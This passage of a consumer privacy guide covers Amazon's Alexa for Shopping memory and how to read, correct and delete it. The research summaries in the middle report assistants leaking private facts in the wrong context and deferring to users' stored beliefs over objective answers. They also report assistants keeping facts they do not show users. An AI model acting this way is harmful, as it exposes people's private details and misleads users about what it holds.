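The main objection to joining the data comes from contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in her 2004 article *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*. The objection applies even if nobody steals the data, leaks it or sells it to another company. In Nissenbaum's account, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the setting in which somebody shared it. A patient who tells a doctor about heavy drinking keeps their privacy, but loses it if the doctor tells the patient's employer. Judging a flow of information requires knowing who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is and on what terms the sender shared it.

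Suppose a woman asks the Echo in her kitchen what she can cook for her partner, Sam, now that his doctor has told him to avoid gluten. A week later, she is choosing snacks for an office party in the shopping app while a colleague looks on, and the assistant suggests gluten-free crackers because of Sam's diet. The assistant is using the same fact about Sam, which came from her and not from him. But she gave it to a kitchen helper to get dinner made, and a shop is now using it to choose what to sell her.

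Defenders of the merged assistant can reply that the woman was dealing with one company, under one account, on both occasions, and that she might be glad of the crackers. Mehta's phrase about a discussion "with Amazon" also treats the speaker and the store as two ways of reaching the same business. People have ordered products by voice through Alexa for years, so the Echo was already a way to shop as well as a kitchen appliance.

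This reply has some merit, but a single company can play more than one role. A hospital may both treat patients and raise funds, but few patients would accept its fundraisers using their test results to decide whom to call. Having a single account doesn't settle the matter either, because the person who agreed to Amazon's terms may not be the person the information is about. Norms change, though, and people have had only a few months to form expectations about this product. If most customers come to think of a home speaker as part of a shop, the objection will weaken for them, but hardly at all for their guests.

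In Amazon's volcano story, the parent asks for supplies for the project "that we talked about", which invites the store to use the earlier conversation, so it is hard to see a violation. In the dishwasher story, by contrast, the assistant brings up the earlier conversation unasked. Few people would mind when the fact is the make of a dishwasher, but they might if it were a diagnosis. Before telling Alexa something at home, a customer can therefore ask whether it would be all right for the same fact to appear on a shopping page while somebody else is looking at the screen.

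People differ in how much they want an assistant to know. Alan Westin's surveys of attitudes to privacy, which researchers still use, sorted people into "fundamentalists", who resist most sharing, "pragmatists", who weigh it case by case, and the "unconcerned". Members of the same household may well belong to different groups. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that users were concerned about language models retaining their private information.

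### Experiments with assistants that remember

Researchers have begun to measure how often AI systems with long-term memory bring up a fact in the wrong context. The experiments below tested systems that work similarly to Alexa for Shopping, but not Alexa for Shopping itself. They show what can go wrong and how hard it is to prevent.

The experiment closest to Nissenbaum's theory is from Meta. In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) invented 10 people and gave each about 147 personal facts about health, money, relationships and other areas. They supplied these facts to a language model as memories and asked it to write messages for about 46 tasks per person, such as applying for a loan or negotiating with a landlord. Another model, GPT-5, had already judged which facts each task needed and which would be out of place, from the viewpoint of each of Westin's three groups.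 The researchers kept only the judgements on which all three agreed.

The researchers then gave each model five attempts at each task and counted the facts it disclosed at least once where they did not belong. The share ranged from 15% for GPT-4o to 69% for Qwen-3 32B, with GPT-5 at 25%. In some messages, models told a hospital emergency room about a withheld $3,500 bonus and gave an employer's benefits office the case number of a divorce.

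These figures accumulate over many messages and are not the odds that any one message will contain a leak. If a fact has a 5% chance of appearing in a message, its chance of appearing at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. For GPT-5, the share of leaked facts rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and reached 25% only when the researchers ran every task five times. This build-up is the most relevant result for a shopping assistant, because a customer may use one for years.

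GPT-4o leaked the least, but it included only 44% of the facts that its messages needed. Instructing GPT-5 to protect privacy reduced both its leaks and the useful facts it included. Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may be one cause of the leaks, since a model can seem helpful by sharing everything. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) supports this with a model that, after extra training for helpfulness, could mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

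The test is limited because its people are artificial and each task involves a single message. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) avoided the dataset for its main experiments because many of the memories make sense only together and the released version lacks a large part of the labels. The models in the test were also writing to outsiders, whereas Alexa for Shopping mostly answers the account holder, so an unwelcome fact would usually reach whoever can see the screen or hear the speaker.

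Pulipaka and colleagues studied replies to the user, which is closer to what happens in a store. They gave 18 models an average of 10 memories each and asked questions to which some of those memories were irrelevant. A model failed a question if an irrelevant memory clearly distorted at least one of three answers. Half of the models failed on more than 53% of the questions. The best model, GPT-5.2, failed on 4% and the worst on 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from a family of models that Amazon used in Rufus, failed on 40%. The researchers deliberately searched for difficult cases, so an ordinary customer should see fewer failures, and newer models may do better.

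A separate set of questions tested whether models would defer to a user's stored beliefs when the question called for an objective answer. The median failure rate was almost 98%, and the average was highest for questions about money. If a store's assistant behaved similarly, a customer who once said that expensive brands last longer might hear that opinion back as advice.

When Pulipaka and colleagues used a stricter filter that let through only memories closely resembling the question, irrelevant memories stopped distorting answers, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. A store that applied such a filter would never embarrass Sam at the office party, but it would probably also fail to account for his diet when he was buying bread.

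Other researchers have found the same pattern with different tests. *OP-Bench* (2026), which has 1,700 test cases, reports that systems with memory commonly repeat personal details or force them into answers, and that existing remedies help only a little. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) describes "personalization fatigue", in which a system keeps bringing up a preference after the user has heard enough about it. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) had a model first work out whether a preference mattered to the request, which fixed 80% of the bad cases they had observed in a large commercial assistant. Much of the problem may therefore lie in how a company builds its product, which customers have little influence over.

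Shoppers have more influence over what information the assistant receives, though less than they may assume. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion chatbot, in June and July 2026. The researchers mentioned up to 83 kinds of personal information about fictional people in ordinary chats, without asking the assistants to remember any of it. They then deleted the chats, left saved memory on and checked what remained. Claude had stored the smallest share of the facts, 31%, and ChatGPT the largest, 81%, but Claude still kept every financial fact. The memories visible to users contained about 20% less than the researchers could show the assistants had stored, and all five assistants disclosed some facts even after a full deletion.

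Amazon also saves details that shoppers haven't asked it to save, so it may later reuse something a shopper mentioned for a single purchase.

### What to share, by type of information

Customers can tell the assistant what they need without saying why. "Show me crackers without gluten" gets the same results whether or not Sam mentions the visit to the doctor. Amazon might still guess the reason, perhaps wrongly, but the customer has not supplied it. *Shopping Companion*, the research project on shopping memory mentioned earlier, recommends that companies also store as little as possible and avoid inferring sensitive traits unless the user clearly intends it. Until customers can check whether Amazon does this, it is safer to follow Amazon's own advice and keep sensitive facts out of the conversation.

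The defaults below are for someone who wants most of the convenience and shares a home or a screen with other people.

| Information | Benefit | Risk | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes | Fewer wrong orders | Low; sizes change, and may belong to someone else | Share, and say whose size it is |
| Pets | Suitable food and supplies | Low; suggestions may continue after a pet has died | Share |
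| Diet | Fewer unsuitable groceries | May reveal an illness or a religion; the assistant may overlook an allergy | Share the ingredient to avoid, not the reason; always read the label |
| Health | More relevant products | May appear in front of others or affect unrelated answers | Do not share; search for the product by name, or buy it elsewhere if the order itself is sensitive |
| Children | Gifts and clothes for the right age | Builds a record about someone who did not choose it | Give an age range when needed; leave out names, schools and birthdays |
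| Money | Suggestions within a budget | May reveal hardship or wealth | Give a price limit for the purchase; leave out income and debts |

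## Reading and correcting the details Amazon has saved

Customers can use the About You page to read and correct the details Amazon has saved about them. Amazon introduced the page in May 2026, but many shoppers discovered it only in October, when some of its stranger entries spread on social media.

### Finding the About You page

Directions published in October differ from the ones Amazon gave in May. The newest come from the technology broadcaster Komando (2026), in *Amazon keeps a secret list of guesses about you*, dated 12 October. On a computer:

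1. Hover over "Hello" and your name at the upper right, and click **Account**.
2. Under **Ordering and shopping preferences**, click **Your Shopping preferences**.
3. Scroll to the bottom and click **Manage your information**.

In the Amazon app:

1. Tap the menu icon with three lines in the bottom bar.
2. Open **Account**, then **Shopping preferences**, then **About You**.

Four days earlier, Arntz (2026) gave the same route for computers in *Amazon has an uncomfortably personal profile on you*, a post on the blog of the security company Malwarebytes. His route through the app began with a tab called **You** and had an extra step, **Account Settings**, before **Shopping preferences**. The two writers may have had different versions of the app. Anyone whose menus match neither description can look for **Shopping preferences**, which appears in both.

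If these steps fail, Amazon's directions from May are worth trying. On a computer, customers hovered over their name, clicked either the name or "Who's shopping? Select a profile", and then clicked **About You**. On a phone, they opened the **Me** tab, tapped their name and tapped **About You**. People who share an account should check which profile is active before reading the saved details, since the assistant's memory is tied to a profile.

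These directions are for the US store. In *A les fesses plates*, the French technology journalist Loupia (2026) wrote that Amazon launched the About You page in the United States. Customers in countries that received the assistant in November may therefore find different menus or no such page.

### What the page contains

Amazon sorts the saved details into categories, and Arntz names "Home and Family", "Interests and Hobbies", "Brands" and "Product Preferences" as examples. Customers have to open a category to see its entries. A detail about a dog could be under family or interests, and a remark about somebody's body fits none of these four names well, so it is best to open every category.

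Stated preferences and inferred details appear together, though the wording sometimes suggests which is which. Komando quotes one entry, "Probably owns a Shark robot vacuum", in which "probably" marks a guess. Another, "Invested in the Apple ecosystem", could just as easily be a guess but has no such word.

The list may be short. Komando found one entry on hers. An empty page may only mean that Amazon has not saved any details yet. A notice to customers, quoted by PPC Land in April, read "Once we have saved some details, you can manage them here."

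Customers can also add details, such as a shoe size or an interest. Komando recommends this because better information should lead to fewer odd guesses. That is sensible for someone who wants better recommendations, but it also gives Amazon more data. A customer who mainly wants Amazon to know less is better off removing wrong entries without replacing them.

It helps to take a screenshot of each category before changing anything. Once an entry is changed or deleted, the customer may have no other record of its original wording, which would be useful in a complaint, a formal request for data or a test of whether the change had any effect.

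### Asking "What do you know about me?"

Customers can also ask the assistant "What do you know about me?", as Amazon suggests, instead of using the menus. This is quicker than opening each category, and the answer can include information that isn't on the About You page. For example, it might mention last month's order for a tent when the page has no entry about camping.

However, the answer is a poor substitute for the page because a language model writes a new one each time. The model may receive only some of the saved details, leave out those that seem unimportant, or combine several into a vague phrase such as "you enjoy outdoor activities". It may also state something false. A customer who reads a summary of hobbies and pets could wrongly conclude that Amazon has saved nothing about health.

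The About You page may not be complete either, since Jarin and colleagues found gaps in the memories that five other assistants showed their users. Narrow questions are likely to bring up more than a single broad one. A customer could ask in turn:

- "What have you saved about my family and pets?"
- "What have you saved about my body, health or diet?"
- "Which brands do you think I prefer, and why?"
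- "What do you know about people I buy gifts for?"

Suppose the page has 12 entries and the assistant mentions nine items, eight of which are on the page. The answer was incomplete because it left out four entries. The ninth item might come from an order, an old conversation or a mistake by the model. Searching the order history and the Alexa history for it may show which.

Typing these questions is better than speaking them in a shared room, where an Echo could read out the details to everyone there. Amazon also saves the questions, because it includes shopping conversations in the Alexa history. Customers who correct something through the chat should then check that the entry in About You has changed, because a reply such as "I'll remember that" does not show that Amazon has removed the old version.

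### "Has flat buttocks"

In early October 2026, an American shopper found the entry "has flat buttocks" on her About You page. She posted it on Meta's social network Threads, where, according to Komando, more than a million people saw it in less than a day. The entertainment site Dexerto reported the story, and technology writers then published directions for finding the page. Loupia described a second American customer, whose page described her husband as having skinny legs.

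The first entry probably came from the purchase of a pair of "butt scrunch leggings", which have gathered fabric at the back. Komando presents the purchase as the cause, while Arntz writes only that the shopper suggested a possible connection. Neither article reports an explanation from Amazon for the entry. Komando's includes no comment from the company, and Arntz relies on Amazon's post from May for its side.

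That post does not address the shoppers' complaint. Amazon says people might want to update their details because their preferences have changed, a past search no longer interests them, or something has happened in their life. In all three cases, the information was once right but is now out of date. The woman on Threads objected to a description she had never given, and might have objected even if it were accurate.

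AppleInsider's *Amazon's About You lets you help Amazon wreck your wallet even more* (2026) called the affair "pearl-clutching" and told shoppers they had only themselves to blame for giving Amazon the data. Amazon's post implies a milder version of this view by referring to the details that customers "share" through their shopping history. Arntz disagrees, arguing that buying something should not count as volunteering every personal detail a retailer can infer from it.

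As AppleInsider says, the shopper gave Amazon the order. A shop has to know what it sold, and most people expect it to use that knowledge to suggest similar products. But the shopper did not provide the sentence about her body and could hardly have predicted it from the purchase. The second customer's husband may have had no part in creating the entry about his legs. Blaming customers makes more sense for details they typed into the box that invited them to say anything about themselves.

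The October posts are poor evidence of how often Amazon gets things wrong, because people share funny or offensive entries and not correct, ordinary ones, such as a note about coffee filters. Komando's single entry was misleading, but one account can't provide an error rate either. The posts do show that Amazon's systems can save an intimate description of a customer or a relative and display it without indicating that it might be wrong.

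**Whether customers can opt out.** Arntz looked for a way to switch off About You and could not find one. Komando told readers on 12 October that "You can't stop the note-taking" but can correct the notes. Amazon may have added a switch since then, and customers can check for one on the Shopping preferences page and in About You itself. To count as an opt-out, a setting would have to stop Amazon from saving new details, because Amazon could start a new list after the current one is cleared. European customers have separate rights to refuse some uses of their data.

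Arntz wants customers to be able to decline personal inferences altogether. He thinks they should not have to correct a profile they never deliberately filled out. When he looked in October, customers who wanted an accurate or empty page had to keep returning to it, because each new order or conversation could add an entry.

### How a purchase becomes a false description

A recommendation can be useful even when the reason behind it is wrong. In Amazon's example, a customer who consistently shops for non-dairy milk may see other non-dairy products. The suggestion works whether the customer is lactose intolerant, is vegan, likes oat milk or buys it for a partner. But if the system saves the sentence "is lactose intolerant", that sentence is wrong in the other three cases.

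Older recommendation systems had little need for written descriptions of customers, because they could record that people who buy one product often buy another. Alexa for Shopping uses large language models, which work with text, so a short description is a convenient way to give them information about a customer. This is probably why About You contains sentences that would be insulting if a shop assistant said them, though Amazon has not disclosed how it writes them.

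False entries can arise in several ways. The examples in this table are invented.

| What the customer did | What Amazon has on record | Possible entry | Where to correct the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent cat food to a sister | An order | "Has a cat" | Improve Your Recommendations |
| Compared walking frames for a father | Searches, pages viewed, perhaps a list | "Has difficulty walking" | Browsing history and the list |
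| Looked at a ferret cage after watching a film | A page view | "Owns a ferret" | Browsing history |
| Bought a cushion advertised for people with back pain | An order and the text of the listing | "Has back pain" | Improve Your Recommendations |
| Wrote in a review that some trousers suit a husband's thin legs | A review | "Husband has skinny legs" | The review |

Komando says Amazon cannot tell gifts from things customers buy for themselves. Her only entry listed her as following the USC Trojans, the sports teams of the University of Southern California. She graduated from Arizona State University, but her son went to USC and she had bought him a lot of Trojans merchandise.

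Waiting for more purchases does not always solve this problem. Suppose 100 customers buy a university sweatshirt, 60 for themselves because they are fans and 40 for someone else. If one purchase is enough to produce the entry "follows the team", the entry is wrong for 40 customers. If the system instead waits for a third purchase, and 30 fans and five gift buyers make one, only five of the 35 entries are wrong, or about 14%, but half the fans have no entry. A mother who keeps buying team merchandise for her son would still get a wrong entry, because her orders look like a fan's. These numbers are invented, and Amazon's post about the page includes neither a threshold nor an error rate.

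Arntz notes that a customer may add an item to a list while researching it for another person. Amazon's post describes how adding gardening tools or seeds to a list can lead to suggestions for soil products and companion plants. Those suggestions would suit somebody planning a friend's allotment, but a saved entry saying that the customer gardens would be wrong. Research into a relative's illness is a more serious case because it often involves many searches in a few days, which can look like strong evidence that the customer is ill.

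**Curiosity.** People also sometimes search for a strange product only because they are curious about it or its price. Looking is free, so a page view should count for less than an order. A system that weighted them equally would produce many entries like the ferret in the table.

Sellers often describe the person a product is meant for. A listing for leggings might promise to lift a flat bottom, and reviewers might say that they do. A model asked to summarise what an order reveals about the customer could then attribute that description to the buyer. This is a plausible explanation for the entry "has flat buttocks", but it is a guess, and the entry could also have come from something the customer wrote. The error would be most damaging with products for incontinence, hair loss or debt, because their listings have to name the problem.

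Amazon lists customers' reviews among its inputs. A customer who writes "my husband has skinny legs and these fit him well" is helping other shoppers choose a size. If Amazon turns this into a saved detail, the entry is accurate, but the reviewer gave the information for another purpose. The published information about the husband's entry doesn't show whether it came from a review, a chat or an order for slim trousers.

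Knowing where a wrong detail came from helps a customer choose the right correction. It makes sense to check past orders first, then lists, reviews and recent conversations. If none of these explains the detail, another person may have used the account.

### Removing or editing an entry

The two October guides describe different ways to remove an entry. In Arntz's version:

1. Open the category and find the entry.
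2. Select **Remove**. Giving a reason is optional.
3. Select **Remove** again to confirm.

Komando instead clicked the entry to deselect it, then clicked a yellow **Save** button. She says this also unsubscribes the customer from any related emails. Her entry was a sports team, so this method may apply to interests that customers can pick from a list, while written descriptions have a Remove button. In either case, reloading the page and reopening the category will show whether the change was saved.

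According to Amazon, customers can use About You to remove information they do not want it to use for personalisation. A removed detail should therefore no longer influence recommendations, but the orders, searches and chats it came from remain.

Amazon does not say whether a removed entry can come back, and this is the most important question it leaves open. In April, it told customers that it would save information "as you shop", so the page keeps changing. An entry might return after the next order for cat food if the systems only examine new activity, or without any new activity if they also go through old orders from time to time. Amazon could prevent both by recording that the customer rejected the detail, but it does not say that it does. It is also unclear whether choosing a reason for the removal helps.

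Removing an entry is enough after a single gift, but editing it may work better when the purchases will continue, such as when a parent sends a parcel every football season. Komando could replace her interest in the Trojans with a note that she buys USC merchandise for her son. Amazon would then have an explanation for her later orders, but it would also have a new and accurate detail about her son, who may not want it there.

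A customer who has removed a sensitive entry should check the page again after a week, and then after the next similar purchase. If the entry has returned, the customer can compare it with the earlier screenshot to see whether the wording is the same.

### Excluding a purchase from recommendations

The next step is to exclude the order itself from recommendations. Amazon's undated help page *Improve Your Recommendations* describes a tool of the same name for doing this. Each past purchase has a switch labelled "Use this item for recommendations", and turning it off tells Amazon not to consider that item. Customers may have to refresh a page to see the result.

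Each item has its own switch, so Komando would have to go through the Trojans merchandise one item at a time. Amazon uses gifts as its example of what to exclude, and groups past purchases with items "Marked as gift". It does not say that marking an order as a gift excludes it automatically, so customers may need to check the switch for those orders too.

The same tool has two other functions. One lets customers remove the "Not interested" mark from a product so that Amazon may show it again. The other leads to the Prime Video watch history, where customers can delete videos so that Amazon does not use them for recommendations.

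An excluded purchase stays in the account's order history, where the customer may need it for a return or a warranty claim. Anyone else who can open that history can still see the purchase, so excluding a present will not keep it a surprise.

Amazon's help page mentions neither About You nor the AI assistant, so it is unclear whether excluding the cat food would also remove "has a cat" or stop the systems from inferring it again. The exclusion might apply only to the rows of suggested products that existed long before the assistant. Customers are better off making both corrections in one sitting, first removing the entry and then excluding the order that probably caused it.

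### Editing the browsing history

Some entries come from products a customer looked at but never bought. According to CyberGuy's *3 Amazon Must-Do Privacy Settings*, the browsing history contains every item a customer has clicked. Customers can delete this history or turn it off. Proton, which sells privacy software, recommends that customers turn it off if they do not want viewed products to influence their recommendations.

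Deleting the history removes the father's walking frames from last week, but new page views will start to fill it again tomorrow. Turning the history off stops Amazon adding tomorrow's page views, though it may leave last week's in place. Someone who has finished researching a sensitive subject needs to delete the relevant items. Someone about to start can turn the history off first, then turn it on again afterwards if they find the reminders of viewed products useful.

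Neither action removes purchases. Amazon lists searches as a separate input, so it could still use the search "walking frame for elderly man" after the product pages are gone from the history. An entry already saved to About You may also stay there until the customer removes it.

These controls include no comparable switch for lists and reviews. A customer can take the walking frame off the list, or edit the review to remove the mention of the husband. If the detail came from a conversation, the customer has to find and delete that conversation in the Alexa history, which does not remove any resulting order. Mozilla Foundation's *Amazon Echo Dot*, an older review of the speaker, gives the example of a pregnancy test bought by voice, where deleting the recording does not remove Amazon's record of the purchase.

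| Correction | What should stop | What stays on record | Can the entry return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove an entry | Use of that saved detail | The orders, searches and chats behind it | Possibly, from old or new activity |
| Edit an entry | Use of the old wording | The same records, plus the new detail | Possibly, beside the corrected version |
| Exclude a purchase | Use of that item for recommendations | The order; perhaps the saved detail | Possibly, from another order or if the exclusion does not cover saved details |
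| Delete browsing history | Use of those past page views | Orders and perhaps searches; perhaps the saved detail | Yes, if the customer views similar products |
| Turn browsing history off | Use of future page views | Earlier history until deleted; orders | Possibly, from searches, orders or chats |

### Testing whether a correction worked

An entry disappears from the page when customers remove it, but they cannot see whether the assistant has stopped using it. They can find out by asking the same questions several times before and after the removal and comparing the answers.

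Comparing one answer from before a detail is removed with one from afterwards is too weak a test of whether the removal changed the assistant's advice. Suppose a customer removes "has a cat" and asks about vacuum cleaners once before and once after. Many buyers have pets, so the assistant might mention pet hair in 60% of its answers to everyone, whatever Amazon has saved about them. Even if the removal did nothing, there would be a 24% chance (0.6 × 0.4) that the first answer would mention pet hair and the second would not.

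A single personalised answer, such as the "swingball" result that ZonGuru reported, is weaker still. A more useful test takes about two weeks:

1. **Choose one entry to change.** Leave all other entries, the browsing history and the purchase exclusions alone until the test is over.
2. **Write down the questions.** They should give the assistant a reason to use the entry without naming it. "Which vacuum cleaner should I buy?" is suitable, but "Which vacuum cleaner is best for cat hair?" would produce a mention of cats in any case.
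3. **Add a question about a different saved detail that will stay in place.** If those answers change as well, something other than the removal is probably responsible.
4. **Decide what to count before seeing any answers.** Here it is whether the answer mentions pets.
5. **Ask each question five times over a week,** always in a new chat and with the same profile, device and delivery address. Save every answer.
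6. **Remove the entry,** reload About You and confirm that it has gone.
7. **Ask everything five more times in the second week,** in exactly the same words.

In this invented example, the customer also has a correct entry, "prefers unscented products", which stays on the page throughout.

| Question | What counts | Week 1, with "has a cat" | Week 2, after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which vacuum cleaner should I buy? | Answer mentions pets | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
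| Which sofa cover is easiest to wash? | Answer mentions pets | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Which laundry detergent should I buy? | Answer mentions unscented products | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

For the two questions about pets, mentions fell from 8 of 10 to 2 of 10. If all 20 results were shuffled and split at random between the two weeks, ten to each, a fall at least this large would occur a little over 1% of the time. The detergent answers did not change, which makes a general change to the assistant a less likely explanation. Together these results would be fairly good evidence that the removal worked.

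The same proportions are weaker evidence when there are fewer repetitions. If the customer had asked only five times each week and mentions had fallen from 4 to 1, the proportions would still be 80% and 20%, but shuffling ten cards would produce a fall at least that large about 10% of the time. Someone who tested ten harmless entries this way could expect about one to give a convincing result by luck.

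The two mentions that remain in the second week do not show that the removal failed. Pet hair is a normal topic when recommending a vacuum cleaner, so the assistant may say "This one picks up pet hair well" even to people who have never owned an animal. "This one will help with your cat" would be much stronger evidence that it still has the detail, and would justify looking for the source.

The test can create new data, since ten questions about vacuum cleaners may lead Amazon to save an interest in them. The assistant's answers from the first week also become part of the conversations it can remember, so an old reply about the customer's cat could influence a new one after the entry is gone. A fresh chat reduces this problem but may not remove it, because the assistant's memory extends across conversations. The calculation with the cards is somewhat too optimistic, because answers given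 on the same account within a few days are not fully independent.

The customer can check further by putting the entry back. If mentions fall when the customer removes "has a cat", rise when they restore it and fall again when they remove it a second time, coincidence is unlikely. This test is reasonable for a cat but a bad idea for a medical condition, because it means giving Amazon that information again.

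If pet mentions stay at 8 of 10 after the removal, the assistant may be using the cat food order directly, or it may mention pets that often to everyone. The customer can exclude that order in Improve Your Recommendations and ask the same questions for another week. If mentions then fall, that would suggest the order mattered more than the saved entry. If they don't, the customer can test the remaining sources, browsing history and old conversations, one at a time.

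## Deleting conversations and voice recordings

The Alexa history contains the conversations that may have led to a recommendation or a saved detail. Customers can open the history in the Alexa app, on an Echo Show or in a web browser, and delete single entries or all of them. How long an undeleted entry is kept depends on a setting and on whether the customer spoke or typed.

### What each request leaves behind

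An Echo starts sending audio to Amazon's cloud when it detects its wake word, usually "Alexa". Amazon then transcribes the audio so that its systems can interpret the request, according to the company's newest account of its practices, *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*. In the Alexa history, customers can play the recording, read the words Alexa recognized and see its reply.

Some entries may contain speech that nobody meant for Alexa. A device can mistake the name "Alex", or the word "Alexa" on television, for its wake word. Amazon also turns on Follow Up Mode for people who join Alexa+, which lets them continue without repeating the wake word. Amazon says Alexa may then treat a remark to someone else in the room as another request. Customers can delete such entries, and they can turn off Follow Up Mode in the device's settings.

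Speech in the shopping app leaves text but no lasting audio, because Amazon deletes the recording after processing the request.

| Request | Recording | What appears in the Alexa history |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken to an Echo | Depends on the customer's setting | Recording, transcript and reply |
| Spoken to the assistant in the shopping app | Amazon deletes it after processing | Transcript and reply |
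| Spoken into the chat window at Alexa.com | Amazon deletes it after transcription | Text and reply, as if typed |
| Typed to Alexa, in the store or elsewhere | None | Typed request and reply |

A plain product search spoken into the app's search bar may not appear in the Alexa history. Amazon says it stores transcripts of voice searches under its general privacy notice, and it mentions the Alexa history only for requests to Alexa. A search for "air fryer" would then belong with the store's search records, while "Which air fryer is easiest to clean?" might go to the assistant and appear in the history. A customer can check by speaking one of each and looking for them in the history.

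### Choosing how long Amazon keeps a conversation

According to Amazon's *Ask Alexa to Delete Your Voice History*, the retention setting is in the Alexa app under **More > Alexa Privacy > Manage Your Alexa Data > Voice and Typed Requests**. Despite its title, Amazon's *Delete Alexa Voice Recordings and Transcripts Automatically* lists the steps for deleting chats by hand rather than automatically.

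| Choice | Voice recordings | Transcripts and typed requests | Voice ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep until deleted | Stay until the customer deletes them | Stay until the customer deletes them | Keeps working |
| 3 months | Go 3 months after the last request in the chat | Go at the same time | May stop working |
| 18 months | Go 18 months after the last request in the chat | Go at the same time | May stop working |
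| Do not save recordings | Go once Amazon has processed the request; older recordings go too | Go 30 days after the last interaction in the chat | Amazon deletes it |

Amazon kept everything by default in May 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), so customers who have never opened this setting can reasonably assume that Amazon still does.

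The last option affects both audio and text, and it removes text sooner than the 3-month setting does. Its main drawback is the loss of voice ID, the feature that lets Alexa recognise who is speaking. Kathy Reid, a doctoral researcher at the Australian National University, notes that features such as a person's own calendar events stop working without it (Reid (2025), in *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will now be sent*). Someone who lives alone may hardly notice. The change may need up to 36 hours to take effect, according to an older British help page, Amazon's *Delete Alexa Voice Recordings Automatically*.

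**Requests spoken in the shopping app** follow a separate rule. According to its May 2026 FAQs, Amazon automatically deletes these recordings but keeps the transcripts until the customer deletes them. A request typed into the same window would fall under the retention setting.

Amazon's newer privacy page omits this rule but does not replace it, and the voice shopping page still refers readers to the FAQs. It is therefore safest to assume the rule still applies and delete these transcripts by hand. Amazon might count picking the 3-month setting as choosing to delete them, but it does not say so. Customers with that setting can check by looking in their history for a request they spoke in the app more than three months ago, in a chat they have not used since.

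### When a chat expires

Amazon groups related requests into a single chat. For example, several questions about places to visit in Paris, asked in quick succession, may appear together. The retention period for the whole chat runs from its last request.

Suppose a customer starts planning a birthday party with an Echo on 1 March and asks the last question on 20 March. The right-hand column shows what happens if they return on 10 April to ask which cake tin they chose, and Alexa adds that question to the same chat.

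| Setting | Last message on 20 March | Another message on 10 April |
|---|---|---|
| Do not save recordings | Transcript goes after 19 April | Transcript goes after 10 May |
| 3 months | Recordings and transcript go after 20 June | After 10 July |
| 18 months | Recordings and transcript go after 20 September of the next year | After 10 October of the next year |
| Keep until deleted | No expiry | No expiry |

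If recordings are not saved, Amazon deletes the audio from 1 March the same day but keeps the words for 49 days, until 19 April. The question about the cake tin restarts the 30 days for the whole chat, so Amazon keeps the words from 1 March for 70 days. Even on the strictest setting, a chat would never expire if the customer returned to it every three weeks.

Under "Do not save", the transcript would already have been deleted by the time of a question on 25 April. Under the 3-month setting, that question would move the deletion date from 20 June to 25 July. Because Alexa groups requests automatically, customers cannot be sure beforehand whether a new question will extend an old conversation. Customers who need a conversation gone by a certain day should delete it themselves.

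Amazon's help pages conflict on when the 30 days begin. In its post introducing the option not to save recordings, Amazon said only that customers could review transcripts for 30 days before deletion began, and the older British page has similar wording. Under that rule, Amazon would delete a transcript from 1 March after 31 March, even if the customer asked more questions later. In the May 2026 FAQs and the newer privacy page, the 30 days start from the last interaction in a chat, so that is the better guide for US customers. The older rule may still apply in Britain.

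### Deleting entries by hand

Amazon's *Review Your Alexa History* gives these steps:

1. Open the Alexa app and select **More**, then **Alexa Privacy**.
2. Select **Review Alexa History**. Some of Amazon's other pages call this **Review Voice History**.
3. Select an entry, or filter the list by date, device or profile.
4. Delete what is no longer wanted, or select **Delete all History**.

Customers can filter their history by device, for example to delete everything said to a device in the kitchen while keeping their shopping conversations. Those who have moved their account to another country's Amazon store have to delete the history for each store separately.

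Saying "Delete what I just said" can work on the original Alexa once the customer has set it up in the app, but Amazon says customers cannot delete their history by voice with Alexa+.

Deletion also takes time, and Amazon gives no deadline. A recording stays visible until the process finishes, so a request hasn't necessarily failed if the entry is still there a few minutes later. Amazon may keep using the data to personalise answers until deletion is complete. Customers can check the list again the next day and look for old conversations in the shopping app's chat window.

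### What can remain after deletion

Deleting a chat removes its recordings, transcripts and typed requests from Amazon's cloud, but Amazon reserves the right to keep much other information from the same conversation. The examples in this table again use the woman who asked her Echo about gluten-free meals for her partner, Sam.

| What may remain | Example | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|
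| Information the customer provided | "Sam avoids gluten" | Remove the entry from About You; look for a note under **Alexa Privacy** |
| Products searched for | Gluten-free flour | Clear the browsing history, though the search itself may stay |
| Actions Alexa took | An order, a reminder, an item on a shopping list | Delete the reminder or list item; the order stays |
| Attachments and summaries of them | A diet sheet she emailed to Alexa | Delete the file in **Review Attachments**; its text or a summary may stay |
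| Feedback copies | A chat she marked with a thumbs down | Avoid sending feedback about a sensitive chat |
| De-identified data | A copy of her request with no link to her account | Nothing after the event |
| Systems already trained | A model that learned from her recording | Nothing after the event; a setting limits later use of recordings |

When a customer shares a document or picture with Alexa+, Amazon extracts the text or writes a description of the image. It may keep these, along with summaries, even after the customer deletes the original. Amazon names no control for deleting them separately, which is a good reason not to share a medical letter just to add a date to the calendar.

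According to Amazon's latest privacy page, when customers report a problem or click the thumbs-down icon beside a chat in the Alexa app, Amazon keeps a copy of the transcript and related information to improve its services. The corresponding answer in the May FAQs did not mention this. The store's assistant also has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but Amazon does not make clear whether using them has the same effect. A customer who complains that the assistant mentioned Sam's diet could therefore cause Amazon to keep a copy of that conversation.

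If an outside developer's skill (an app for Alexa) handled the request, deleting the chat does not delete any information the developer has stored. Amazon's list of exceptions also includes "other information related to your requests", which is too broad for customers to tell exactly what will remain.

### Removing both the chat and the preference

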